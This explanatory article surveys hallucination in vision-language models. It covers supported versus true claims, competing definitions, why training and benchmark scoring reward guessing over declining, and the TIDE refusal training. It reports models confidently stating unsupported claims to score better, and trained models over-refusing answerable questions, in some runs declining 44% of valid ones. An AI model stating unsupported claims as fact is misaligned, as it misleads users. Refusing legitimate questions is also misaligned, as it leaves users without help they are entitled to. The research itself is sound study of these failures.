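# Hallucination in vision-language models: answers unsupported by the image or by retrieved sources, and how they are measured

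## What counts as a supported answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and ask about things in front of a phone camera. Many products also search for documents or similar pictures before the model answers. Sometimes the answer contains a fluent, specific statement that neither the image nor the search results support. Researchers call this hallucination, a term taken from psychology, and still disagree about what it covers.

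Judging whether a claim is supported starts with identifying the evidence in view, which is the image and any retrieved material the model had when it answered. A claim is supported, or grounded, when that evidence is enough to establish it and unsupported when it isn't, regardless of whether the claim is true.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Tyne Bridge in Newcastle, England, and asks, "When was it built?" The bridge, a big steel arch with stone towers at its ends, opened in 1928. It looks a lot like the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932.

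### From photograph to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A photograph isn't text, so a separate network, the vision encoder, has to turn it into vectors that the language model can use.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, processes an image. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into square patches 14 pixels on a side, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, and computes a vector for each patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors. A final layer converts these to the width that the language model uses, and they go into the prompt with the user's question.

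That final conversion can be a single matrix multiplication. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), computes $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's image features, $W$ is a learned matrix and $H_v$ is a sequence of visual tokens with the same dimensions as word vectors. Newer models are more elaborate. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The principle is the same, though. In the preceding Qwen generation, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

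The model's evidence is the image it receives, which may be less detailed than the user's original. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude models limit an image's edge length and its number of visual tokens, with one token for every 28-by-28-pixel square. The token limit is 1,568 on the standard tier and 4,784 on the high-resolution tier, and the software shrinks any image that exceeds it. Under the standard limits, a phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels becomes about 1,270 by 950. Lettering 30 pixels high on a plaque shrinks to less than 10 pixels, so the model may be unable to read a date that the user can read in the original.

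The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, a paper on detecting hallucinations, express the probability of a whole answer as a product with one factor per token. For a three-token answer $w_1 w_2 w_3$, with $q$ for the question and $I$ for the image, the product is

$$P_\theta(w_1 \mid q, I) \cdot P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1, q, I) \cdot P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2, q, I).$$

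The model computes a single probability for each possible next token from the image, the question, the tokens already written and its weights $\theta$, which store a great deal about the world from training (parametric knowledge). If it answers "1928", the output doesn't show whether this came more from the image or from the weights.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching material for the question and adding it to the model's input. For the bridge, the system can search the web with a text query such as "steel arch bridge stone towers". It can also turn the whole photograph into one vector, compare that with the stored vectors of millions of captioned pictures, and return the closest matches. Or, once it has a candidate name, it can look the name up in a database and retrieve an entry with a field for the opening date.

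The system adds the retrieved documents to the prompt as more tokens. In the formula above, the set of these documents, $D$, appears with $q$ and $I$ to the right of each bar. The model processes the retrieved text like the rest of the prompt, so it can copy from it, misread it, or ignore it and rely on information stored in its weights.

Image search ranks results by visual resemblance, so a highly ranked result may show a different object from the one in the query. A search on a photograph of the Tyne Bridge may well return the Sydney Harbour Bridge near the top, with a caption and a link to a page of reliable dates about the wrong bridge.

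### Sorting an answer claim by claim

Answers mix supported and unsupported statements, so it makes sense to judge each atomic claim, the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. Suppose the photograph shows a legible sign with the bridge's name, the search has found a page on the Tyne Bridge's history, and the model writes: "This is the Tyne Bridge, a red steel arch. It opened in 1928 and carries 70,000 vehicles a day."

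The sign supports the name and the page supports the year. The photograph contradicts "red" because the paint is green. Neither the photograph nor the page contains any information about traffic, so the figure of 70,000 is not established. Contradicted claims and claims that are not established are both unsupported, but they need different fixes. The colour needs to be corrected, while the traffic figure needs a source or should be removed.

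These labels have a precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Tong and colleagues apply the idea to images, using the image, the question and a reference answer as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis.

The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) count a statement as a hallucination if it is "more specific than it should be" given the image. Students used these guidelines to mark up 20,000 answers. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the image shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is supported if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. "The man is a teacher" is a hallucination unless, for example, he is standing in front of a classroom of students.

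The Eiffel Tower rule relies on the annotator knowing what the tower looks like and where it stands, because the word "Paris" doesn't appear in the image. Whether an answer is supported therefore depends on the reader's background knowledge, which varies. Someone from Newcastle recognises the Tyne Bridge at a glance, but someone from Sydney may be just as sure that it is the Sydney Harbour Bridge. A retrieved photograph with a caption reduces this dependence, because anyone can compare it with the original image.

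Small changes in wording also affect which answers count as supported. Mickus and colleagues used a judge model (a model that grades other models' answers) to pre-select part of their material, and its prompt opens by defining a hallucination as text that "contradicts the image". This definition is narrower than the rule for the human annotators. Taken literally, it would not count the beach in Thailand as a hallucination, since nothing in a picture of a generic beach rules Thailand out.

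### Support and truth

If the sign is legible, there is no doubt which bridge it is, and only the date is in question. The date can be supported and true, supported but false, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

| | The date is true | The date is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The retrieved page gives 1928, and so does the answer | The retrieved page has a misprint, 1938, and the answer repeats it |
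| Unsupported | The search finds nothing, and the model answers 1928 from memory | The search finds nothing, and the model answers 1932 from memory |

An unsupported answer is a problem even when it is correct (the lower left cell), though people resist this idea. The user sees the same kind of sentence in both lower cells. A photograph of a bridge doesn't show the year it opened, so without a page to consult, the user can't tell good recall from a bad guess. The model will usually recall the year correctly for a famous bridge, but it may not for a footbridge in a small town, and its answer will sound just as sure.

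A claim that contradicts the evidence can also be true. For example, the page may misprint the bridge's date while the model gives the correct one, 1928. Whether that is a fault depends on the user's purpose. The answer helps someone who asked for the bridge's date, but it is wrong if the question was what date the page gives.

### Two links, and how one can fail unseen

Suppose a user shows a model a photo of a bridge and asks, "When was it built?" If no sign in the photo gives the date, the answer needs support from both the photo and a retrieved page. The photo has to be enough to identify the bridge, and the page has to give the date that same bridge was built.

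The usual test of whether retrieved sources support an answer comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement $s$ is attributable to a set of sources $P$ if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". The definition also includes a time $t$, which fixes the meaning of phrases like "15 years ago". The sources can be web pages or parts of a knowledge graph, and the hearer may reason from them. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, the statement that he was 25 at its release is attributable to the passage, even though the passage never mentions his age. The test deliberately does not cover whether the sources are correct, and Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality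 to a separate assessment.

Before applying the test, the checker has to rewrite each sentence so that it stands alone. "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." This is the risky step when an image is involved. If the user asked about a bridge in a photograph, "It was built in 1932" becomes "The bridge in this photograph was built in 1932." The sources for that claim have to include the image, because no web page mentions this user's photograph.

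Suppose the system mistakes the Tyne Bridge for the similar-looking Sydney Harbour Bridge and retrieves a page about the Sydney bridge. A checker who takes the name from the answer will rewrite the claim as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", compare it with the page, and pass it. The claim is true and the citation supports it, but it is the wrong answer to the question. The only error is the unstated claim "this is the Sydney Harbour Bridge", which the checker never tested against the picture.

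The label for that unspoken claim depends on how the photo is framed. A tight crop of the arch and towers might leave the bridge's identity open, so that the claim is not established. A wider view that includes the curved glass concert hall on the Gateshead bank contradicts the claim. The answer "If this is the Sydney Harbour Bridge, it opened in 1932" is supported in either case because it relies only on the page.

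Models can misidentify what an image shows, or identify it correctly and get the facts about it wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from a Google benchmark in which models answer questions about images and supply the background facts from memory. Asked what a Mexican locomotive in a picture was and when it was introduced, a model identified the engine correctly but gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for the individual unit, where the reference answer has 1949. In another example, the picture shows a South and Central American butterfly of the genus *Racta*. The model took it for *Thymelicus*, a different genus of the same family, and said the likely species are common in Europe and parts of the Middle East. That is reasonably accurate for *Thymelicus*, so a page about that genus would have confirmed it even though the picture shows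 a different butterfly.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

In computer vision, "hallucination" was once a favourable term. It referred to software that fills in plausible detail when it enlarges a blurry image (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). The unfavourable sense developed in machine translation, summarisation and image captioning.

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination come from summarisation research. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles behind them. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, as when a summary calls a candidate for mayor of London the "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader couldn't infer from the article. For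 example, one summary placed the mayoral election in 2016, which is true but unsupported, because the article never gives the year. Maynez and colleagues thought additions from background knowledge were acceptable if they were factual, but they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That percentage is weak evidence about current models, since it comes from 2020 systems, but it does show why an unsupported addition deserves a check before anyone relies on it.

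Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their definitions. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. These definitions correspond to "contradicted" and "not established". Later papers have changed the definitions again. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for text-only models, uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies both terms to an image model's conflicts with real-world knowledge. Anyone comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers needs to check how each paper defines it.

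Research on images began with a narrower notion of hallucination. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied captions that mention objects absent from the picture. In their opening example, a model describes a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while a rival caption that didn't mention the bench scored 0.54. Object hallucination was the first kind the field measured, and it is still the main focus of many benchmarks. It doesn't cover the bridge question, where an answer can give the wrong year even if it places every object correctly.

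"Grounding" has a second sense that regularly causes confusion. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, as in much of computer vision, visual grounding is the ability to locate a target in the image, typically by drawing a box around it. A model can do this and still give an unsupported answer. For example, it can draw a perfect box around the Tyne Bridge and then date the bridge from memory, or from the page about Sydney. An answer can also be fully supported without depending on any particular region of the image, such as "the photograph was taken in daylight".

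### The dispute over definition

Should hallucination mean conflict with the input, conflict with the world, or conflict with whatever a given task takes as its reference?

Bang and colleagues argue for a version of the input view, defining a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in the prompt or in its training data. Their main reason is that judging factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and at times controversial, while judging consistency with the model's own sources does not. They add that hallucination and factual error have different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, whereas retrieval supplies facts. The definition's results can look odd, as their examples show. If a model trained up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest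 Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. If a model reads a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, it hallucinates if it answers Paris.

The part about training data is hard to apply because developers rarely publish what they trained on. Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data included Wikipedia, and they have to make things up to be confident that the data didn't include them. This part is also too lenient for questions about images. If a model answers "1928" from memory, the answer counts as supported because it agrees with the training data, even though the user has nothing to check it against.

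In everyday usage, whether an answer is a hallucination depends on facts about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines a hallucination as a "plausible but false or misleading response", and gives the example of lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine after filing research that cited invented cases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly refer to "plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. This definition fits the harm in the legal example, since the court cared that the cases didn't exist. It also suits theoretical work, because it lets Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors and prove results about the error rate for any kind of language model, including those that search. Its drawback, as the table above shows, is that a lucky guess counts as a success and a faithful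 report of a misprinted page counts as a hallucination.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper that first appeared in December 2025, hold that these camps are making different choices within one scheme. Whoever runs an evaluation has to specify a reference world $W$ (what counts as true), a view $V$ (the part of it that the model can see) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when sources disagree). Together these give every atomic claim $c$ in an answer to the input $x$ a value

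$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\},$$

and the answer hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false. The argument for this is practical. Benchmarks already make such choices without stating them, so a headline like "40% fewer hallucinations" has no clear meaning, and a model can improve at staying faithful to documents while getting worse on facts about the world.

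The scheme works well for the mistaken bridge. Let $W$ be the facts about bridges and $V$ the photograph plus the Sydney page. "This is the Sydney Harbour Bridge" is then false, and we can also tell that the search contributed to the failure, because a page on the Tyne Bridge is in $W$ but not in $V$.

The definition works less well for claims that the reference cannot settle. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer about Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, that includes a made-up capital and a population of two million. The retrieved document states that the country has no real capital, so that claim is false. The population is unknown, so under the definition it is not a hallucination. When the model has only the photograph, the date "1928" is also unknown if the photograph is the reference, but true if the world is the reference. One could add a rule that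 whatever the source omits is false, and Liu and colleagues do stipulate in their summarisation example that the article is a complete description of events. That assumption would not be sensible for a photograph, which omits almost everything about its subject.

This is a strong reason to define hallucination by support when answers rest on an image and retrieved pages. A hallucination is then an unsupported claim, true or false, stated as if it were supported. The definition covers the misidentified bridge, the date from memory, and what researchers call a mirage, where a model describes an image it never received. A user who only wants the year may find it pedantic to fault a correct answer, but a model can meet this strict standard without withholding anything if it says what the answer rests on. For example, it could answer, "Probably 1928, from general knowledge; the page I found is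 about a different bridge."

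## Why training lets a model ignore the image

In training, a model's score depends only on how much probability it gave to the correct answer. The score doesn't show whether the model relied on the image, and often the answer doesn't either. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that a model can therefore ignore images and still score almost as well in training as one that uses them. They add that ordinary training data contain no examples of what to do when the image is missing or wrong. Their experiments support the claim about missing images much better than the claim about ignored ones.

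### The price of not looking

Each training example consists of an image $V$, a question $Q$ and a correct answer $A$. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is the average over examples of

$$-\log_2 p_\theta(A \mid Q, V),$$

where $p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs one bit, and one quarter costs two bits.

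No model can bring the average below the entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has both the question and the image. Someone who has only the question faces an uncertainty of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

which is what the image adds for someone who already knows the question.

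To define ignoring the image, Ahmed and colleagues imagine swapping it for another image $V'$ that could have come with the same question, and measure how far the model's answer probabilities move. If $P_V$ stands for those probabilities with the original image and $P_{V'}$ for those with the replacement, the measure is an average over questions and images:

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_V \,\|\, P_{V'})\big].$$

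The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. So $G$ is zero exactly when the model's answers don't depend on the image.

Their first proposition is that the best model with $G = 0$ has a loss exactly $I(A; V \mid Q)$ above that of the best model overall. The proof uses the fact that this kind of loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. A model that uses the image does best by matching how often each answer is right for that question and image, which leaves a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$. A model with $G = 0$ gives the same probabilities for a question whatever the image, so it does best by matching the frequencies for the question alone, which leaves a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference between the two losses is $I(A; V \mid Q)$.

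Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of questions of some type, and the image always settles the matter. A model that uses the image can reach a loss of zero. A model that ignores it does best by always giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. That costs 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", so the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per answer}.$$

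Ignoring the image raises the average loss by a full bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common, but by only 0.08 bits if "yes" is right 99% of the time. The increase is also smaller when images are less informative. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, and the image settles half of the questions but gives no information about the rest, ignoring it adds 0.23 bits.

The proposition describes which models have a low loss. It doesn't establish that training produces a model that ignores images, since a penalty of 0.47 bits still favours using the image. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark after the proof. They still expect trouble because the language model has already been trained extensively on text when it first receives images. It can immediately predict many answers from the question, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from. This explanation is a hypothesis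 about the training process, and the proposition doesn't depend on it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested how predictable real questions are by putting 4,751 of them, from ten datasets, to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the image. At least one model answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues at Stanford had reported similar results earlier in 2026. Lucky guesses can inflate the 46% figure, because many of the questions were multiple choice. On those, at least one model was right 61% of the time, but five models guessing at random would have reached 70%. On open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, the figure was 17.5%.

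The comparison between datasets is more informative. Having the image raised average accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, and by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. These gains suggest that ignoring the image barely reduces accuracy on some kinds of question and severely reduces it on others, though they don't measure $I(A; V \mid Q)$ directly.

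A model can also use the image and still miss the part that matters. In an example from *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the question is what some cows are eating. The reference answer is grains, but a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answers hay, and keeps answering hay as the picture gets blurrier. The same arithmetic covers this case. If $S$ is the coarse scene, then

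$$I(A; V \mid Q) = I(A; S \mid Q) + I(A; V \mid Q, S),$$

and a model that uses only the coarse scene loses just the last term. If most cows in the training pictures eat hay, that term is small. Such a model would pass a test based on $G$, because its answer would change if someone replaced the cows with a beach.

The same argument applies to inputs other than images. Some robots run on models that turn a camera view and a written instruction into movements, and these models can learn to ignore the instruction. If every training scene with a cup comes with the instruction "pick up the cup", the robot can learn to pick up cups without using the words. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows that if the scene leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most $\epsilon$ above the best. *LangForce* (2026) derives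 the same limit.

### Inputs that training leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues consider training data in which every question is paired with the image it is about. Their second proposition starts from the observation that the loss then does not constrain how a model answers when the image is blank or wrong. Two models that agree on the training data have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is black and the other describes a tumour. This much follows from the definition of the loss.

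The model still has to produce some probabilities for a black image. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that would usually accompany the question:

$$P_{\text{blank}}(a) = \sum_v w_v\, P_v(a).$$

Here $P_{\text{blank}}(a)$ and $P_v(a)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to answer $a$ with a blank image and with image $v$. The weight $w_v$ is the model's learned estimate of how likely image $v$ is to come with the question. If one kind of image has most of the weight, the model answers as if it had received an image of that kind. Given a black image and the question "Where is the colon most prominent from this view?", an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied that the colon appeared most prominent in the upper right quadrant. The account would explain this answer if the colon usually appears there in scans that come with such questions.

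This account may also explain why answers about missing medical images lean towards alarming findings, as Asadi and colleagues observed. People tend to ask about a scan because it shows something abnormal, so a scan that comes with a question is most likely to be an abnormal one.

The averaging is an assumption, because nothing in the loss forces a model to fill the gap this way. The premise that training never includes unsuitable images also simplifies reality. Public datasets such as VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people, include questions that nobody can answer from the photograph. In an early version of the experiment, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged a problem with 35% of blank images and 66% of images from an unrelated domain, so it must have learned something about such inputs.

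### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose one remedy for each proposition. For models that ignore the image, they add a contrast between images. The model receives a question with $K$ candidate images, only one of which is correct, and each image gets a score for how much it raises the probability of the right answer $a$ compared with a blank:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \frac{P_v(a)}{P_{\text{blank}}(a)}.$$

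The contrast loss is low when the correct image has a clearly higher score than the others. A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so its loss is $\log K$, or 2.32 bits with five candidates. If images carry any information about answers, a model that uses them fully has a lower loss. Provably, then, no model that ignores images can minimize the ordinary loss plus any positive multiple of the contrast loss. But $P_{\text{blank}}(a)$ is the same for all the candidates and cancels out, so the contrast loss doesn't train the model's answer to a blank image.

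The remedy for missing and wrong images is to include them in the training data. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its own image and the correct answer, with a black image, with a different image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray), and with an image from another domain. In the last three cases, the model is trained to refuse with a response such as "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank."

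The full method, TIDE, runs a contrast stage before this refusal stage. The theorem doesn't apply to the contrast stage, which uses a simpler comparison between questions and images that leaves out the answers.

The test used 1,000 new questions, each in the same four versions, and ten open models from 2024 or 2025 with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the models were trained more than once, with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using a caption of whichever image the model had received. It counted an answer as unsupported if the answer treated a blank or wrong image as the right one. The unmodified models gave unsupported answers for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images, and the trained models for 2.9% to 18.1%. The rate fell in every configuration.

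The judge's rates were somewhat higher than human estimates. It gave 45% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14% after training, while estimates based on people's labels for a sample of the same answers were 39% and 12%. That difference doesn't threaten the result. A bigger limitation is that the models are much smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026. In larger Qwen2.5-VL models, the rate before training fell to 38.6% at 32 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion, so size reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

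Training also made models refuse questions that they could have answered. This false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was highest in the seeds with the fewest unsupported answers. One run of InternVL3-8B reduced unsupported answers to 2.9% but declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the models' thresholds for declining. In one Qwen model, lowering the score of the refusal's first word cut false abstention from 29% to 10% on development questions but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%.

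The most useful evidence about the theory comes from leaving out parts of the training data. The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the refusal stage alone, covering unsupported answers on each kind of invalid image and valid questions that it declined.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
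| None (unmodified model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and wrong images | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Correct images, with refusals of unanswerable text questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

More ordinary training data made hallucination much worse, whereas the second proposition predicts only that it wouldn't help. A plausible reason is that the short reference answers taught the model not to add caveats, since just instructing the unmodified model to answer directly also raised its overall hallucination rate from 45% to 90%. Training on blank images fixed the problem for blank images but didn't help with wrong ones. Training the model to refuse in general helped very little, so it needed examples in which the image itself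 was the reason to decline.

In the early version of the experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using only the contrast that the theorem covers. The rate of unsupported answers fell only from 75.9% to 71.8% under a stricter judge that was given only the answers, even though the contrast training itself had worked. On 64 training questions, the share in which the correct image got the highest of five scores rose from 75% to 94%.

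The model scored 75% before this training, while a model that ignored images could do no better than chance, which is 20%. So it already used images when it had them, and it answered anyway when it didn't. The image-ignoring model in the first proposition therefore describes it poorly, and the gap in the training data explains more. This isn't a strict test of the theorem, which requires training on the contrast and the ordinary loss together. Still, the refusal stage alone did about as well as the full method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 6.1% unsupported answers against 6.0%.

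None of this confirms that models fill in the likeliest image, because almost any theory predicts that a model will decline more often after training on thousands of refusals. The effect did extend to new material. When one domain was left out of training, the average rate on it was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% for the full method trained on every domain. A direct test would have to compare answers about blank images with the pictures that usually accompany the same questions.

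### Marks for guessing

The way developers score models may partly explain why they don't already train them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text will inevitably make some errors, because arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks give that answer no credit.

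If a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever $p > 0$. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it declines to answer more often.

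If this reasoning holds for image questions, accuracy scores will favour models that answer without adequate visual evidence, especially when the wording makes the answer easy to guess. In the 90% example, a model shown a black image scores an average of 0.9 points per question by saying "yes" and nothing by reporting that the image is black. Kalai and colleagues note that search doesn't remove this incentive, because the model still has to choose between guessing and admitting it doesn't know whenever the search finds nothing useful.

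The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty, so that guessing improves its expected score only above a stated level of confidence. That would deter wild guesses, but it wouldn't make a model use the image. Answering "yes" about the black image would still score better on average than declining at any threshold below 90%, because the expected penalty depends on how likely the answer is to be true, and an answer the image doesn't support can still be very likely to be true. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses a score better suited to image questions. On VizWiz, it gives credit for correct answers, and for declining only when the dataset labels the question unanswerable.

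A leaderboard also affects training only indirectly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that new scoring rules change the training reward only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Rewarding "I don't know" directly during training works, at least for text. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for this response significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

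Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind these models. They say a transformer continues text in statistically likely ways and has no internal means of detecting that an answer lacks grounding. They consider a refusal another learned string of words, and think only an external checker can reliably force a model to abstain.

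Refusals are learned, and a transformer can learn to make them depend on the evidence. After training with TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers to 0.4% of blank images, averaged over four seeds, while its accuracy on valid images stayed close to the original. Its internal state contained much of the necessary information even before this training. A simple classifier using that state separated valid from invalid inputs with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

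Models can also act on some of this information without retraining. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) gave five small models the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". In dense simulated fog, with visibility of 7.8 metres, four of them chose it on 85% to 97% of questions. The fifth chose it on 96% of questions about clear images. When the option was reworded as "I don't know", one of the four chose it only 53% of the time, down from 85%. In *Dr. No* (2026), models told to reply "unanswerable" when the image didn't support an answer identified many more of the unanswerable questions on the UNK-VQA benchmark, but their accuracy on the answerable ones fell sharply.

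The critics have a stronger case when a model has to judge its own reliability. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how SimpleQA answers would be marked. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Models have a similar difficulty with wrong images from the right domain. Even after TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 24% of the questions paired with such images as if it had the correct picture.

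## What unsupported answers look like in annotated errors

Two kinds of unsupported claim are easy to confuse. One is plausible invention, where the model supplies a specific name, date, number or finding that fits the scene. The other is a generic rule of thumb, where the model states what is usually true of things of that kind without checking the one in the picture. Mickus and colleagues described both in their guidelines for people writing imitation hallucinations for their dataset, SHEEP. They explained that a model given a surprising image, such as a three-legged cat, may fabricate something ungrounded or describe "the most probable situation", for example "this cat has four legs".

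### Telling the patterns apart

In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected unedited answers from six small open models and labelled the unsupported words. One question, "Who owns this house?", was about a picture of a miniature house inside an open suitcase. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Noonan", and GLM-4.6V-Flash answered that the owner was unknown.

In an example from SHEEP, MiniCPM-V 4.5 was asked in French what the black sheep was doing. It answered that the sheep was grazing and added that its lowered head was visible. All three annotators marked the black sheep itself as absent from the image. The SHEEP guidelines give the simpler example of "This restaurant serves Mexican food", in which annotators should mark "Mexican" if nothing in the picture indicates the cuisine.

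Unsupported answers based on rules of thumb sound more reasonable. When asked what shape some food was, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Round", while two other models described a triangular slice of pizza. "Round" fits a whole pizza better than the slice in the photograph. In another picture, Qwen3.5-4B answered that the taller bottle contained water, "likely used for hydration during the tennis match". That may be true, but the reason is about tennis matches in general, not this bottle. The model that kept answering "hay" about cows eating grain, even as the picture got blurrier, also seems to have relied on a rule of thumb.

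One way to tell the patterns apart is to hide the picture and ask someone to guess the answer from the question. Most people would guess that a cat has four legs, but nobody would guess "Noonan". A rule of thumb follows from the category, so the model should give the same answer for most other pictures in that category. An invention is one of many answers that would have fitted equally well. Some answers fall in between, as when two models in HalluWord answered that a cake some children were holding was chocolate, a specific but common flavour.

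Most error taxonomies don't distinguish answers based on a rule of thumb from misreadings of the image, because they classify what is wrong with an answer, not how the model arrived at it. In SHEEP, "four legs" is a miscount whether the model relied on the rule that cats have four legs or miscounted the legs in the image. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does have a category called "prior bias" for plausible answers that follow the statistics of a scene regardless of the actual image. But an annotator can't tell from a single answer whether the model used the image. Testing that requires a comparison, such as asking the same question about a different cat or an edited picture.

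### Why a rule of thumb is harder to mark

"Cats have four legs" is a generic, a generalisation without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". Frank and Allaway (2025) point out in *VISaGE*, which presents a dataset of typical and exceptional specimens, that a generic stays true despite exceptions. "Lions have manes" is true even though lionesses don't have them. A very small change in wording can therefore turn an answer from a true statement about a category into a false one about the animal in the picture.

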